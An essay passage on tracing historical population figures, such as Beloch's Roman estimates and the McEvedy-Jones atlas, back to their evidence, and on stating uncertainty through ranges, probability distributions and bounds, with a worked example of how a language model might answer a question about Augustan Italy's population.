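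He also warns that a pessimistic verdict can be self-fulfilling, because if everyone agrees a question is hopeless, nobody develops the method that would have answered it. Widely used models could make this worse by telling every student who asks that a question is hopeless.

Currie (2018), in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, is more hopeful than Turner. He calls historical scientists "methodological omnivores" because they use whatever evidence they can get, and he mentions palaeontologists who described an extinct platypus species from a single tooth. Miyake, in a review also titled *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, explains that much of this evidence is not a trace of the event itself. Researchers worked out how an extinct marsupial-like predator killed by comparing it with other sabre-toothed animals. Researchers also use links between past events. Many think that a period when ice covered most of the Earth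 influenced the Cambrian explosion, a later burst of animal evolution, so evidence about the ice is also indirect evidence about the animals. Computer simulations can fill some of the remaining gaps.

Miyake objects that Currie shows such evidence exists without showing that it is strong enough to make up for poor traces. The comparisons of Roman Italy with Prussia and medieval Italy support this objection, since they shifted opinion without settling the question. Another 2018 review, *Adrian Currie's "Rock, Bone, and Ruin"*, on the blog Extinct, points out that Currie's opening list of reasons for pessimism includes the loss of much information about the past, but his later lists omit it. Currie compares traces to the ripples from a pebble thrown into a pond, recorded in a series of snapshots, but the reviewer replies that there is normally no camera at the pond to record them.

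### Unread evidence and destroyed evidence

In the autumn of 2026, people solved dozens of historical ciphers with AI models. The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

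Nobody had fully read Church's letter for 217 years, but the information in it was never lost. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model worked from a blurry reproduction in a 1969 French Army journal. The letter had been ignored in an online archive. Church explained that codebreaking by hand takes a lot of time and that historians have more important problems to solve. A model that called the letter unreadable in 2025 would have been wrong, because the evidence was there and nobody had put in the effort to decode it.

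Ciphers suit AI because a proposed solution can be proved or disproved, which is not true of every historical question. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists this among the conditions that make a problem tractable for current models, along with digitised data. The right key turns two dozen lines of symbols into a sensible account of troop positions, while a wrong key almost always produces nonsense, so a sensible result is very strong evidence that the key is right. The Roman census offers no such check, because every reading of "heads" gives a population that somebody can defend.

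Tomokiyo said some ciphers may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help. A few could be unsolvable in principle. If a message is so short that several keys turn it into sensible text, no solver can tell which key the writer used.

The Herculaneum papyri are another kind of unread evidence. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE turned hundreds of scrolls to carbon, and unrolling one risks destroying it. Researchers now X-ray the scrolls and use AI to find the writing inside. In June 2026 a team in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling, of a treatise on ethics. Scholars therefore haven't read everything that survives from the Roman world. But a treatise on ethics is unlikely to explain how officials ran a census, and the other scrolls may be no more useful, so the papyri are only a weak reason to expect an answer.

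Much larger collections have gone unread simply because of their size. The Straits Times describes one project that is transcribing 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts and another that has trained a system to read 14,600 Latin pages from the medieval archives of Notre Dame in Paris. The Notre Dame system recognises 88% to 94% of characters correctly, which is accurate enough to find a passage but not to trust a number in it. If errors were independent, the system would read a six-character numeral correctly only about 46% to 69% of the time.

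New measurements can also help when the evidence was already visible. Estimates of Easter Island's population when Europeans arrived range from about 3,000 to about 15,000. In 2024 the archaeologist Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images and machine learning to map the island's rock gardens, where islanders spread stones over the soil to help crops grow. They found much less garden land than earlier studies had assumed, and probably too little to support the larger population. The number of people the island could support also depended on how much food came from the sea and other land, so the finding favours the lower figure but doesn't prove it.

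### What an empty search shows

A careful search in a promising place can still mislead. Cleland describes how the palaeontologist Peter Ward searched Spanish sea cliffs for ammonites, extinct relatives of squid, just below the layer that marks the end of the Cretaceous. The closest he found was 10 metres below the layer, which suggested that ammonites had died out tens of thousands of years before the meteorite struck. He then found plenty within a metre of the layer in France, a short way up the coast.

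The more likely a search was to find a record that exists, the more strongly an empty result suggests that the record is lost. Suppose a search would find an existing record 20% of the time. The probability of finding nothing is 1 if the record is lost and 0.8 if it exists, so the likelihood ratio in favour of loss is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If the search would succeed 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20. A model that has run a few web searches is usually much closer to the first case, especially if the record would be in an excavation report or an archive that is not online. It can report that it found nothing, but it has no grounds to say that the record is lost.

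The Seshat databank turns this distinction into rules. Its code book provides the following codes for whether a past society had some trait, such as written law or professional officers:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| present, absent | There is evidence that the society had the trait, or that it lacked it |
| inferred present, inferred absent | No source settles the matter directly, but other evidence implies an answer |
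| [absent; present] | It is uncertain whether the trait appeared during the period |
| absent_to_present, present_to_absent | The trait appeared or disappeared at an unknown point between two dates for which there is direct evidence |
| {absent; present} | Experts disagree |
| suspected unknown | A research assistant has studied the topic and suspects that gaps in the record rule out any other code |
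| unknown | An expert has studied the topic and confirms that those gaps rule out any other code |
| not applicable | No other code makes sense, as with limits on a ruler's power in a society that had no ruler |
| blank | Nobody has worked on the entry, or it needs more work |

Numbers follow similar rules. A figure without brackets means high certainty and no disagreement between experts. Square brackets enclose a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, leaving 5% at each end. Curly brackets enclose experts' conflicting figures. Coders attach uncertainty to the value, never to the date, so that a program can read the entries.

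The codes for inference keep assistants from giving up too early. If a society moved goods overland across large rivers and built mostly in wood, a coder may infer that it had bridges even if no source mentions one, since wooden bridges rot. If many of its writings survive and none mentions a work of fiction, the coder may infer that it had no fiction. Inferring absence from silence works only if the surviving texts would probably have mentioned the trait, so it would not work for Augustus's possible census reform. Coders have to explain every inference in writing so that later historians can challenge it.

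Even an expert's "unknown" can be revised, because if a second expert disagrees, the code has to show the disagreement. The population of Augustan Italy would not count as "unknown" under these rules, because experts have published figures for it. The rival totals would go in curly brackets.

Seshat's current database stores the value and the coder's confidence separately. Its coding protocols list four tags: confident, inferred, suspected and undecided. "Suspected" applies only to unknown values and flags the entry for review by a senior researcher. The protocols give three examples of population entries with no number. Ubaid-period Iraq is tagged "suspected" because the original coder had entered "suspected unknown". Isin-Larsa-period Iraq is tagged "undecided" because somebody had written a good description with a reference but never chosen a value. Neolithic Yemen is tagged "confident"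 because the coder was sure that the population is unknown. Anyone who trains or tests a model on the numbers alone would see three identical blanks, although only the Yemen entry records a judgement that the evidence is missing. According to the protocols, even confident unknowns normally need some review.

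## Tracing a published historical number back to its evidence

A number in Seshat's tables can be as ambiguous as a blank cell. "54 million" looks the same whether officials counted that many people or a scholar estimated the figure from very little evidence. A conjectural number is one based on assumption or analogy rather than a count or measurement. Its author usually publishes it with a warning, but later writers copy the number without the warning, and eventually it appears in tables beside real counts.

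Tracing such a number means following the citations back to whoever published it first and reading how they arrived at it. It also means recording what they counted (which people, in which territory and in which year) and what they assumed, such as a growth rate, because a number based on an assumption is no more reliable than the assumption. The last step is checking whether the figures that seem to confirm the number are independent or come from the same source.

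### The atlas behind the data

Many economists who study long-run growth take their population figures from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were candid about their methods: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

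The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined how McEvedy and Jones made their population figures in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He reports that they admit there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages. For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. They still print early totals for both countries, and Burma's go back to 400 BCE.

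McEvedy and Jones sometimes started from a country's first census and worked backwards. This can work well with good records. The historians Wrigley and Schofield started from the 1841 census of England and Wales and used births, deaths and rougher estimates of migration to reconstruct the population of every year back to 1541. Few countries have such records, so McEvedy and Jones often had to assume the growth, and they seem to have liked round numbers. In their estimates, the population doubles between the years 1 and 1000 in 35% of the countries with figures for both dates. They also have England gaining 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700, while Wrigley and Schofield found faster growth in the first half-century and a slight decline in the second.

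McEvedy and Jones also wanted population to rise along a smooth curve, and they defended their world total for 1 CE partly because it fitted one. When they had no data for a country, they sometimes based its population on a neighbour's. They give Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and they give Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. For the earliest periods, they often judged what kind of economy a place had and how many people that economy could have supported.

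That last method makes the reasoning circular when economists use the figures to study growth. In a pre-industrial society, extra output tends to support extra people, so economists often use population as a stand-in for the size of the economy. But suppose McEvedy and Jones gave medieval Poland a certain population because they thought its economy could support that many. An economist who uses that figure to measure Poland's economy is only recovering McEvedy and Jones's opinion of it. As Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation, "all you get back from the econometric model is the assumption" behind the figure. McEvedy and Jones rarely explain which figures they made this way, so it is hard to know how many have this problem.

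### Why rounding matters

McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below 1 million to the nearest 100,000 and those between 1 and 10 million to the nearest 250,000, with coarser steps above that. They give Portugal 900,000 people in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%. The unrounded figures could be anywhere from 850,000 to 950,000 and from 1.125 to 1.375 million, so the increase could be anything from 18% to 62%. (Guinnane gives 19% to 58%, slightly narrower than the rounding rule allows.)

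Economists often assume that errors in their data are "classical", meaning unrelated to the true values. Classical errors in the outcome variable make estimates less precise but do not bias them. In an explanatory variable, they shrink that variable's estimated effect towards zero and can distort the other estimates. Rounding larger populations more coarsely can violate the assumption. Guinnane simulated the digits that McEvedy and Jones had rounded off, and found a statistically significant correlation between population and rounding error in 72% to 94% of runs, depending on the year and the assumed distribution.

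Rounding is probably one of the smaller errors in the atlas, since a guess about Poland in the year 1000 could easily be wrong by more than Portugal's rounding. But McEvedy and Jones state the rule in their introduction, so anyone who read it could have seen that the usual assumption was doubtful.

### Which results depend on the atlas

In 2011 Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian used the atlas to test whether the potato made Old World populations grow. They found that after 1750 populations grew more in countries with more land suited to potatoes. Their data cover 47 African countries, but the atlas divides Africa into only 12 regions. When economists split a region into countries, each country inherits the region's growth rate. Guinnane calls the results "hard clones", and they supply 76% of Nunn and Qian's African observations. He reran their main analysis without them:

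| Countries included | Estimated effect of the potato | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0325 | 0.0116 |
| All except African clones | 0.0296 | 0.0172 |
| No clones from any continent | 0.0575 | 0.0209 |
| No African countries | 0.0207 | 0.0184 |

The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate, and by convention an effect smaller than about twice its standard error could plausibly be zero. Guinnane concludes that the result depends critically on Africa or its clones, which slightly overstates the role of the clones. Removing the African clones hardly changes the estimate and mainly increases the uncertainty, as we would expect if they added rows to the dataset but no information. Removing all clones makes the estimate larger. But removing Africa altogether cuts the estimate by about a third and leaves it barely larger than its standard error. The potato may still have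 raised populations, but the data support this much less firmly than one would expect from 1,552 observations.

Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor's 2011 study of pre-industrial growth uses the atlas's population figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Their main result remained significant when Guinnane removed the clones, but the size of the effect changed greatly. Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth, who also relied on the atlas, found in 2015 that the relative populations of two states had almost no effect on who won battles in early modern Europe. Poor population figures could have produced that result, since errors in an explanatory variable can hide its effect.

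Economists who used the atlas had already defended it in their papers. Ashraf and Galor acknowledged measurement problems but called their sources "unparalleled" in coverage and standard in the field. Those are reasons to use the figures when nothing better exists, but they don't show that the figures are accurate. Nunn and Qian argued that classical errors in the outcome would not bias their results, and that their method removes any error specific to a country or a period. Guinnane answers that the errors are not classical, and that errors in guesses need not stay constant within a country or a period. Daron Acemoğlu and his co-authors used statistical techniques for mismeasured variables, and Guinnane says they tend to use the atlas as carefully as one can.

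Guinnane worries that economists who accept conjectural population figures discourage the research that would replace them, but he does not argue that all historical population figures are useless. Better ones already exist for many countries, especially after 1500, and new research could improve the estimate for Poland in 1400.

Comparing the atlas with other datasets is a weak test of its accuracy, because several of them drew on it. For example, the economist Angus Maddison changed only 23% of the atlas's observations for the year 1000 in his widely used historical figures. McEvedy and Jones also largely made the atlas's world totals agree with earlier ones, so that agreement is weak support for the atlas, although some economists cite a US Census Bureau page that shows it.

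Growth curves fitted to such data may have the same weakness. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* reports that the growth rate of world population rose 4.6-fold after 4700 BCE. There was no world census then, and if researchers assumed smooth growth when estimating the underlying totals, the curve partly reflects that assumption.

### From Beloch's 54 million to modern estimates

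Estimates for the whole Roman Empire also share sources. In 1886 Beloch put the empire's population under Augustus at 54 million, in what Scheidel calls a "highly conjectural" reconstruction. By 1899 Beloch preferred a figure of up to 100 million for the second century. In 2000 Bruce Frier gave 45.5 million for 14 CE and 61.4 million for 164 CE. According to Scheidel, Frier took the figures for 14 CE largely from McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas, with some adjustments, and reached those for 164 CE by assuming growth of 0.15% a year. The modern figure of about 46 million in the St Andrews post is probably Frier's, and if so, it rests largely on that atlas.

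| Estimate for the empire | Date described | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Beloch, 54 million | Reign of Augustus | Conjectural reconstruction |
| Frier, 45.5 million | 14 CE | Largely McEvedy and Jones |
| Frier, 61.4 million | 164 CE | The 14 CE figures plus assumed growth |

Most of the difference between Beloch's 54 million and Frier's 45.5 million comes from Asia Minor and Syria. Beloch gave them about 19 million people, a density they did not otherwise reach until the twentieth century, and Frier gave them about 12.5 million. Frier's total is lower mainly because he changed an implausible assumption, not because anyone found a new count.

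Careful scholars also make copying errors. Scheidel's survey gives Frier's figure for Italy in 164 CE as 8.6 million. Copies of Frier's table give 7.6 million, an increase of 8.6% since 14 CE. The regional figures add up correctly only with 7.6 million. Scheidel seems to have copied the percentage instead of the population.

Websites quote two versions of a later range for the Roman Empire's peak population. Ancient History Sites' *How Many People Lived in the Roman Empire?* gives 59 to 76 million as the range of modern estimates, but 59 to 72 million as Scheidel's own. WorldAtlas' *How Many People Lived In The Roman Empire?* also gives 59 to 76 million, and other writers attribute that range to Scheidel's chapter *Demography* (2008).

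The higher limit may come from a different reading of the Augustan census, though it looks like a misprint. Tables based on the chapter give Italy 8 to 9 million people in 165 CE on the usual reading and 12 to 13 million on the rival one. That difference of 4 million is exactly the gap between 72 and 76, so both ranges could be Scheidel's, under different assumptions. This is a guess, and checking it means comparing both ranges with the chapter.

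### Guesses about slaves

The census counted citizens, so historians have to add slaves to get a total for Italy. Beloch added 2 million and Brunt 3 million, which Scheidel calls "a pure guess". Frank, who defended the high count, added 4 million. Scheidel (2005) instead built an estimate from smaller components and concluded that Italy had no more than 1.5 million slaves. His later survey uses a range of 1 to 1.5 million.

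The choice of slave estimate changes the total for Italy. Brunt estimated 7.5 million people in 14 CE, including 3 million slaves. With Scheidel's range for slaves and the same free population, the total falls to between 5.5 and 6 million. The choice also changes the proportion of slaves in the population, which is 40% on Brunt's figures, a third on Beloch's and roughly a fifth on Scheidel's. A reader who finds only "a third of the people in Italy were slaves" would not know that the figure includes a guess.

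### Errors in public text

Reports sometimes attach a number to the wrong population. Turchin and Scheidel's *Coin hoards speak of population declines in Ancient Rome* concerns the citizen population of Italy, and the university's account of the study in UConn Today gives no total for the empire. In the 2009 press coverage, Live Science's *Ancient Rome's Real Population Revealed* put the entire empire at 4 to 5 million people, while Torrice (2009), in *Buried Treasure Fills in Ancient Roman Puzzle*, gave about 5 million for the Italian peninsula.

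The Live Science figure matches the census totals under Augustus, so the writer probably mistook the number of citizens for the population of the empire. The figure is too low for the whole empire, since Scheidel argues that Roman Egypt alone had 5 to 7 million people.

Other errors change an estimate's date. Brewminate's *Demography of the Ancient Roman Empire* says the population peaked at 60 to 70 million after the Antonine Plague of the 160s. The estimates for 164 and 165 CE describe the population before the epidemic reduced it.

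A table's layout can also mislead when every number in it is copied correctly. One online table of states in 1 CE lists Han China at 57,671,400 people, or 22.62% of the world, and the Roman Empire at 54,000,000, or 21.18%. The Chinese number comes from a census, which may have missed people, while the Roman number is Beloch's conjecture. The shares use a world total of 255 million, but the same page lists other scholars' totals from about 169 to 297 million. Those totals would put the Roman share anywhere from 18% to 32%, so the two decimal places are meaningless. The table also places a figure for Syria that matches Frier's, 4.3 million people, under Beloch's total for the empire.

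*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024), which tests AI models on history, says that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from "50 to over 150 million". It cites Scheidel's 2004 article on migration in Roman Italy, but the abstract of that article gives no range for the empire. It argues that Italy had 5 to 6 million people, not 14 to 20 million. The body of the article might still mention an empire-wide range, so the citation is doubtful but not necessarily wrong. The upper limit is also surprising, because Scheidel wrote in 2007 that supporters of the high count for Italy had yet to publish a total for the empire, and the highest estimate he mentions is Beloch's 100 million.

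### The Americas before 1492

Estimates for the Americas before European contact differ even more. Published figures for central Mexico range from 2.2 to 52 million, and those for the United States and Canada from 0.9 to 18 million. According to Guinnane, later work on North America north of Mexico City has narrowed the range from 1.2–18 million to 1.2–6.1 million. He adds that the remaining disagreement is not due to a lack of research.

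Epidemics, forced labour and violence killed many people before anyone made a reliable count. In 1966 Henry Dobyns estimated the original population by working back from the lowest population after contact, using a "depopulation ratio" of 20 to 1. If 500,000 people remained in a region, that ratio implies an original population of 10 million, while a ratio of 5 to 1 implies 2.5 million. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the ratio, even if the survivors are well documented.

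David Henige attacked such estimates in *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998), pointing out that most start from travellers' accounts or colonial records, which are often poor evidence. A missionary had reason to exaggerate the number of baptisms, for instance, and one writer might repeat another's number without counting anyone. Multiplying such a figure by a carefully chosen ratio does not make it more reliable.

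One reply is that researchers no longer depend on documents alone. Laser scanning from aircraft has revealed large areas of ancient cultivation in the Amazon, which makes the lowest population estimates there harder to believe. But archaeologists have surveyed only some regions, and it is difficult to estimate population from fields or broken pottery, so the new evidence gives weaker support to any particular total for the hemisphere.

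Another reply is that the extremes exaggerate the uncertainty. Alexander Koch and colleagues combined published estimates by region and got 60.5 million people for the Americas, with the middle half of their results between 44.8 and 78.2 million. If the results follow a roughly bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of them would fall between about 25 and 135 million, a range whose top is about five times its bottom.

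That interval describes the spread of published estimates, and the true uncertainty could be larger. Koch and colleagues included earlier studies without judging their quality, so one doubtful ratio used in ten estimates could count ten times. They also seem to have combined the regions as if their errors were independent. If the same mistake made estimates too high in several regions, the errors would not cancel out and the range for the hemisphere would be wider.

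### What repetition could do to a model

A language model trained on public text could have the same problem with repeated estimates. Suppose 100 pages copy Beloch's estimate of 54 million and one page explains that nobody counted those people. The copies add no evidence, but each gives the model another example of "54 million" following text about the empire's population, so training should make the model more likely to answer with that number. The explanation appears only once, so the model may not learn to include it.

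This is an inference from how training works. Researchers could measure the size of the effect by training copies of one model on texts that differ only in how often a made-up estimate appears with and without its caveat, then testing how often each copy states the estimate as fact.

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five tests of models' historical abilities. Performance drops sharply as the tests move from contaminated data, which models may have seen in training, to decontaminated data. It also falls as they move from Western to global history and from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. These results suggest that familiar text accounts for some of the high scores, but the evidence is indirect. The comparison does not separate familiarity from the other changes or measure the effect of repeating a conjectural number.

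Repetition could also mislead a model that searches the web. If it finds the range 59 to 76 million on several sites, it may treat the sites as independent confirmation even if they all copied one source. To avoid this, it would have to follow the citations and count the original estimates instead of the pages.

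## Answering with what the evidence does support

A model that has traced the published estimates of Roman Italy's population to their sources still cannot give the true figure. But it can rule out 2 million or 40 million, because neither fits any reading of the census, and tell the user that most specialists favour the lower end of the remaining range.

Sometimes a range is enough to answer what the user wants to know. In 212 or early 213 CE, the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to almost all free people in the empire. Historians disagree about how much this changed because they don't know how many people were already citizens. Lavan (2016), in *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE*, describes a consensus that the share was unknowable on current evidence. Earlier historians had counted names on inscriptions, which mostly record people who could afford them. Lavan instead considered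 the five ways of becoming a citizen, such as serving in the army or being freed by a Roman master, each of which could produce a limited number of citizens. He concluded that citizens probably made up 15% to 33% of free people in the provinces. If the share was anywhere in that range, Caracalla's grant changed the status of most free provincials. *The Army and the Spread of Roman Citizenship* (2019) covers only the military route and estimates that roughly 0.9 to 1.6 million soldiers and children gained citizenship that way between 14 and 212 CE.

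### From one number to a spread of numbers

Lavan proposes that historians state estimates as probability distributions, which give the possible values and how strongly someone believes in each. An ordinary range leaves much of this out. In an example from the University of St Andrews post, Scheidel's range of 59 to 72 million for the empire's peak population doesn't show how unlikely 40 or 100 million would be. This omission matters more when somebody multiplies the population by another uncertain number, such as consumption per head.

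In *Probabilistic Modelling in Ancient History*, the opening chapter of the collection *The Uncertain Past*, Jew and Lavan explain the method with an old question. How many people could Attica, the territory of Athens, feed with its own grain, on average, between 500 and 300 BCE? The answer affects how far Athens depended on imports. Published estimates run from 71,000 to 150,000, mainly because historians assumed different yields and amounts of farmland. One critic dismissed such models as lending "a spurious authority" to guesses.

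In 1988 Peter Garnsey published three values for each of the seven uncertain inputs:

| Input | Minimum | Likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Attica under grain | 10% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Share of grain land under barley | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| Barley yield (kg per hectare) | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |
| Wheat yield (kg per hectare) | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Barley losses | 16.7% | 25% | 50% |
| Wheat losses | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
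| Grain eaten per person per year (kg) | 150 | 175 | 230 |

Attica covers about 240,000 hectares, so the likely values give:

Grain land: 240,000 × 0.175 = 42,000 hectares

Barley after losses: 33,600 × 800 × 0.75 ≈ 20.2 million kg

Wheat after losses: 8,400 × 600 × 0.667 ≈ 3.4 million kg

People fed: 23.5 million / 175 ≈ 134,000

(Garnsey's own answer was 132,000, because the yields in the table are rounded.)

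Jew and Lavan used three values for each of seven inputs and calculated all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The most pessimistic combination gives an estimate of 23,000 people fed, and the most optimistic gives 500,000. But over 80% of the combinations give between 30,000 and 210,000, because a result near either end requires most of the inputs to be extreme in the same direction.

This count treats Garnsey's minimum as just as probable as his likely value, and it ignores everything in between. Monte Carlo simulation, named after the casino, avoids both problems:

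1. Choose a distribution for each input. One option is a triangle that peaks at the likely value and falls to zero at the minimum and maximum.
2. Draw a random value for each input. One draw might put 14% of Attica under grain and 85% of that under barley, with yields of 950 kg for barley and 450 kg for wheat, losses of 40% and 20%, and 200 kg eaten per person.
3. Combine the values. This draw feeds about 90,000 people.
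4. Repeat thousands of times and read off the spread, for instance the range that contains 95% of the results.
5. Find out which input matters most by fixing each one in turn and seeing how much the spread shrinks.

A rough version of the last step needs only a calculator. With the other inputs at their likely values, raising the share of land under grain from its minimum to its maximum raises the estimate from about 77,000 to 230,000. Doing the same with barley yield raises it from 91,000 to 206,000, but with wheat yield only from 125,000 to 144,000. A model asked what would improve the estimate could therefore suggest evidence about how much land the Athenians sowed, and leave out wheat yields.

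Lavan's study of citizenship used 41 inputs. Setting them all to their extremes gave a range of 7% to 85%, which is too wide to be much use. But in 50,000 random draws, 95% of the results fell between 15% and 33%. Eight inputs caused over half of the uncertainty. Fixing those eight at their midpoints narrowed the range to 19% to 27%, while fixing the other 33 narrowed it only to 16% to 31%.

### Why the average is a bad answer for Italy

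The range for citizenship narrowed because errors in many separate inputs partly cancel. Errors about Italy's population cancel much less, because the largest disagreement is over one question, whom Augustus's officials counted.

Suppose a historian gives a 70% weight to a total near 6 million and a 30% weight to one near 15.5 million. (The second weight is generous, given how few specialists still accept the high count.) The mean is:

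0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 15.5 = 4.2 + 4.65 = 8.85 million

Neither side defends 8.85 million, and the historian who supplied the weights doesn't believe it. It also happens to be close to Hin's 8.2 million, so a reader could take it as support for the middle count, even though this calculation gave that count no weight. Adding a margin of error makes things worse, because a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put about half of its probability between 7 and 13 million, a range to which the historian assigned no probability.

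Climate scientists face a similar choice when dozens of rival models give different projections, and they usually merge them into one. Manski (2026) objects to this in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. One defence of merging is that the average projection is more accurate than the models are on average. Manski answers that this can follow from algebra alone, as the Italian figures show. The mean of 8.85 million is wrong whichever reading is true, yet its squared error is smaller than the weighted average of the two readings' squared errors: 8.1 against 27.1 if the truth is 6 million, and 44.2 against 63.2 if it is 15.5 million.

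A reply should therefore give both readings, and the middle count too if there is room. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, warns that readers shown an average with an interval tend to remember only the average. It suggests leaving the average out of a plot so that readers have to look at the spread.

Someone who needs the population for a further calculation can do it twice, once with each estimate. At Garnsey's 175 kg per person, Italy would have eaten about 1.05 million tonnes of grain a year on the low count and 2.7 million on the high count. Manski similarly advises climate policymakers to keep every credible model and choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for whichever model turns out to be right.

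### Are the probabilities made up?

Critics could object that Lavan's proposal has historians invent the probabilities. He accepts that everything depends on his subjective judgement of the inputs, and that the simulation only calculates what someone who shares those judgements should believe about the result. He replies that historians already rely on such judgements whenever they call something "likely", and that numbers make the judgements visible. *Epistemic uncertainty, subjective probability, and ancient history* adds that a single best estimate already implies a distribution, but leaves the author's beliefs about every other value unstated.

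Readers can check Lavan's judgements because he states them. He chose wide limits and treated all values between them as equally probable, which exaggerates the chance of extreme results. But his limits for the provincial population in 14 CE, 33 and 48 million, come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas and from Beloch, and are themselves conjectural. He also provisionally rules out Crawford's suggestion that 6 to 7 million citizens lived outside Italy. Under Lavan's limits for population and slavery, that many citizens would have made up 13% to 27% of free provincials in 14 CE, instead of the 4% to 7% he starts from. Readers who take Crawford's suggestion seriously therefore have reason not to accept 33% as the upper limit for 212.

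Inputs can also depend on each other. Suppose two inputs each have a 10% chance of being very high. If they are independent, both will be very high in 1% of draws, but if they always move together, that rises to 10%. Lavan didn't know how strong such links were, so he made assumptions that would widen his range. He treated inputs as perfectly correlated where he expected them to rise together, and as independent where he expected one to offset the other. Other studies handle these links less carefully. In *History and Probability*, a favourable review of *The Uncertain Past*, Netz (2024) questions a chapter on how often ruined peasants in Roman Egypt abandoned their children. The model treats harvests and deaths as unrelated, but some of the children it counts as abandoned might have died at home in the bad years.

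The main objection for unanswerable questions is that a probability distribution can hide how little the evidence contributed. If a historian gives the low count a 70% probability and a new passage has a likelihood ratio of 1, the probability stays at 70%, but in print it looks like a finding. The historian can avoid this by reporting the starting odds and the likelihood ratio separately, or by saying that the preference for the low count comes from judgements about growth rates and settlement and that no document confirms it.

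Monte Carlo simulation does not solve this, because it only carries beliefs about the inputs through to the result. Somebody still has to compare the result with what else is known. Netz cites a chapter whose central estimate of the Roman money supply was about as large as the usual estimate of the whole economy. Comparison with other pre-modern societies suggests the money supply should be at most half the size of the economy. The chapter's author concluded that the economy must have been bigger than usually estimated. Netz replies that the evidence for the size of the economy is stronger, so the correction should mainly lower the estimate of the money supply.

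### Reporting only the bounds

When nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities, Manski instead reports only the bounds that follow from the data and stated assumptions. Economists call this approach partial identification.

His basic example is missing data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that archaeologists find a register of 1,000 households. Only 800 entries are legible, and 40% of those households, or 320, own slaves. Anywhere from none to all of the other 200 households could own slaves too, so the true share is between 32% and 52%. If we assume the damage was random, we get exactly 40%. That assumption is reasonable if damp spoiled scattered pages, but not if somebody tore out the richest district. Finding more registers with a fifth of their entries missing would not narrow the bounds.

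The census of 28 BCE can be treated in the same way. Each row of this table adds an assumption to the first one:

| Assumptions | Roman citizens in 28 BCE |
|---|---|
| The total is accurate, and the officials counted at least 30% of citizens | 4.1 to 13.5 million |
| They also counted only legally independent people, at least 40% of citizens | At most about 10 million |
| Or they counted only adult men, 30 to 31.5% of citizens | 12.9 to 13.5 million |
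| Or they counted every citizen | 4.1 million |

The 10 million is an upper limit. Hin's own estimate is well below it because she thinks more than 40% of citizens were legally independent.

The table shows that stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Supporters of all three readings could accept the first row, at least roughly, but they disagree about the others. When each side publishes only its own row, they produce what Manski calls "dueling certitudes".

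Several bounds on the same quantity can together give a narrower range than any one of them alone. In one of Manski's examples, three doctors' records give bounds of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% on a survival rate. If the rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must be between 50% and 60%.

Netz objects to bare intervals, complaining that historians who put the population of Athens between a few tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand "tell us nothing". That is too harsh for the range in the first row of the census table, which rules out many figures, but the row omits that most specialists favour the lower end. A model can report the bounds and add the specialists' preference, labelled as a judgement. A full distribution is worth giving when, as in Attica, the answer depends on many inputs that people can estimate separately.

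### A poor reply and a good one

A good reply contains what the sources record, the rival readings, the range they leave, the reason the evidence cannot choose between them, and what would change that. Suppose a user asks how many people lived in Italy under Augustus. This reply is poor:

> The population of Roman Italy under Augustus was approximately 8.85 million. Ancient population figures are always uncertain, so this estimate warrants caution.

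The number has no source and far too much precision. The warning would fit any ancient figure, so it doesn't tell the user what is uncertain about this one. A better reply would be:

> Italy probably had about 6 to 8 million people, including slaves, but no surviving source is conclusive. The census of 28 BCE recorded 4,063,000 "heads" of citizens, and historians disagree about whom that covers. If it means all citizens, Italy had roughly 5.5 to 6.5 million people. If it means only citizens who were legally independent, Italy had about 8 million, and if it means only adult men, about 15 million. Most specialists prefer the first reading because it fits archaeological surveys and implies plausible population growth. Few still defend the last. The census text doesn't specify who was counted, but finding a copy of the officials' instructions could resolve the disagreement.

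The answer gives the range first because some users will read no further. It includes the disputed word alongside the recorded number, so the user can see why careful historians reach different totals. The phrase "Most specialists prefer" shows that favouring the low count is a judgement. The last sentence names a particular kind of document, which is more helpful than saying that further research is needed.

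Other questions call for replies with different content and length. A reply about Attica has no rival readings to describe, but it should name the inputs that matter most. For Caesar's last breakfast, the model can give hardly any range, so a sentence or two is enough. If the user asks for a single number, the model can answer "about 6 million, on the reading most historians accept" and still mention the dispute.

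### How readers respond to uncertainty

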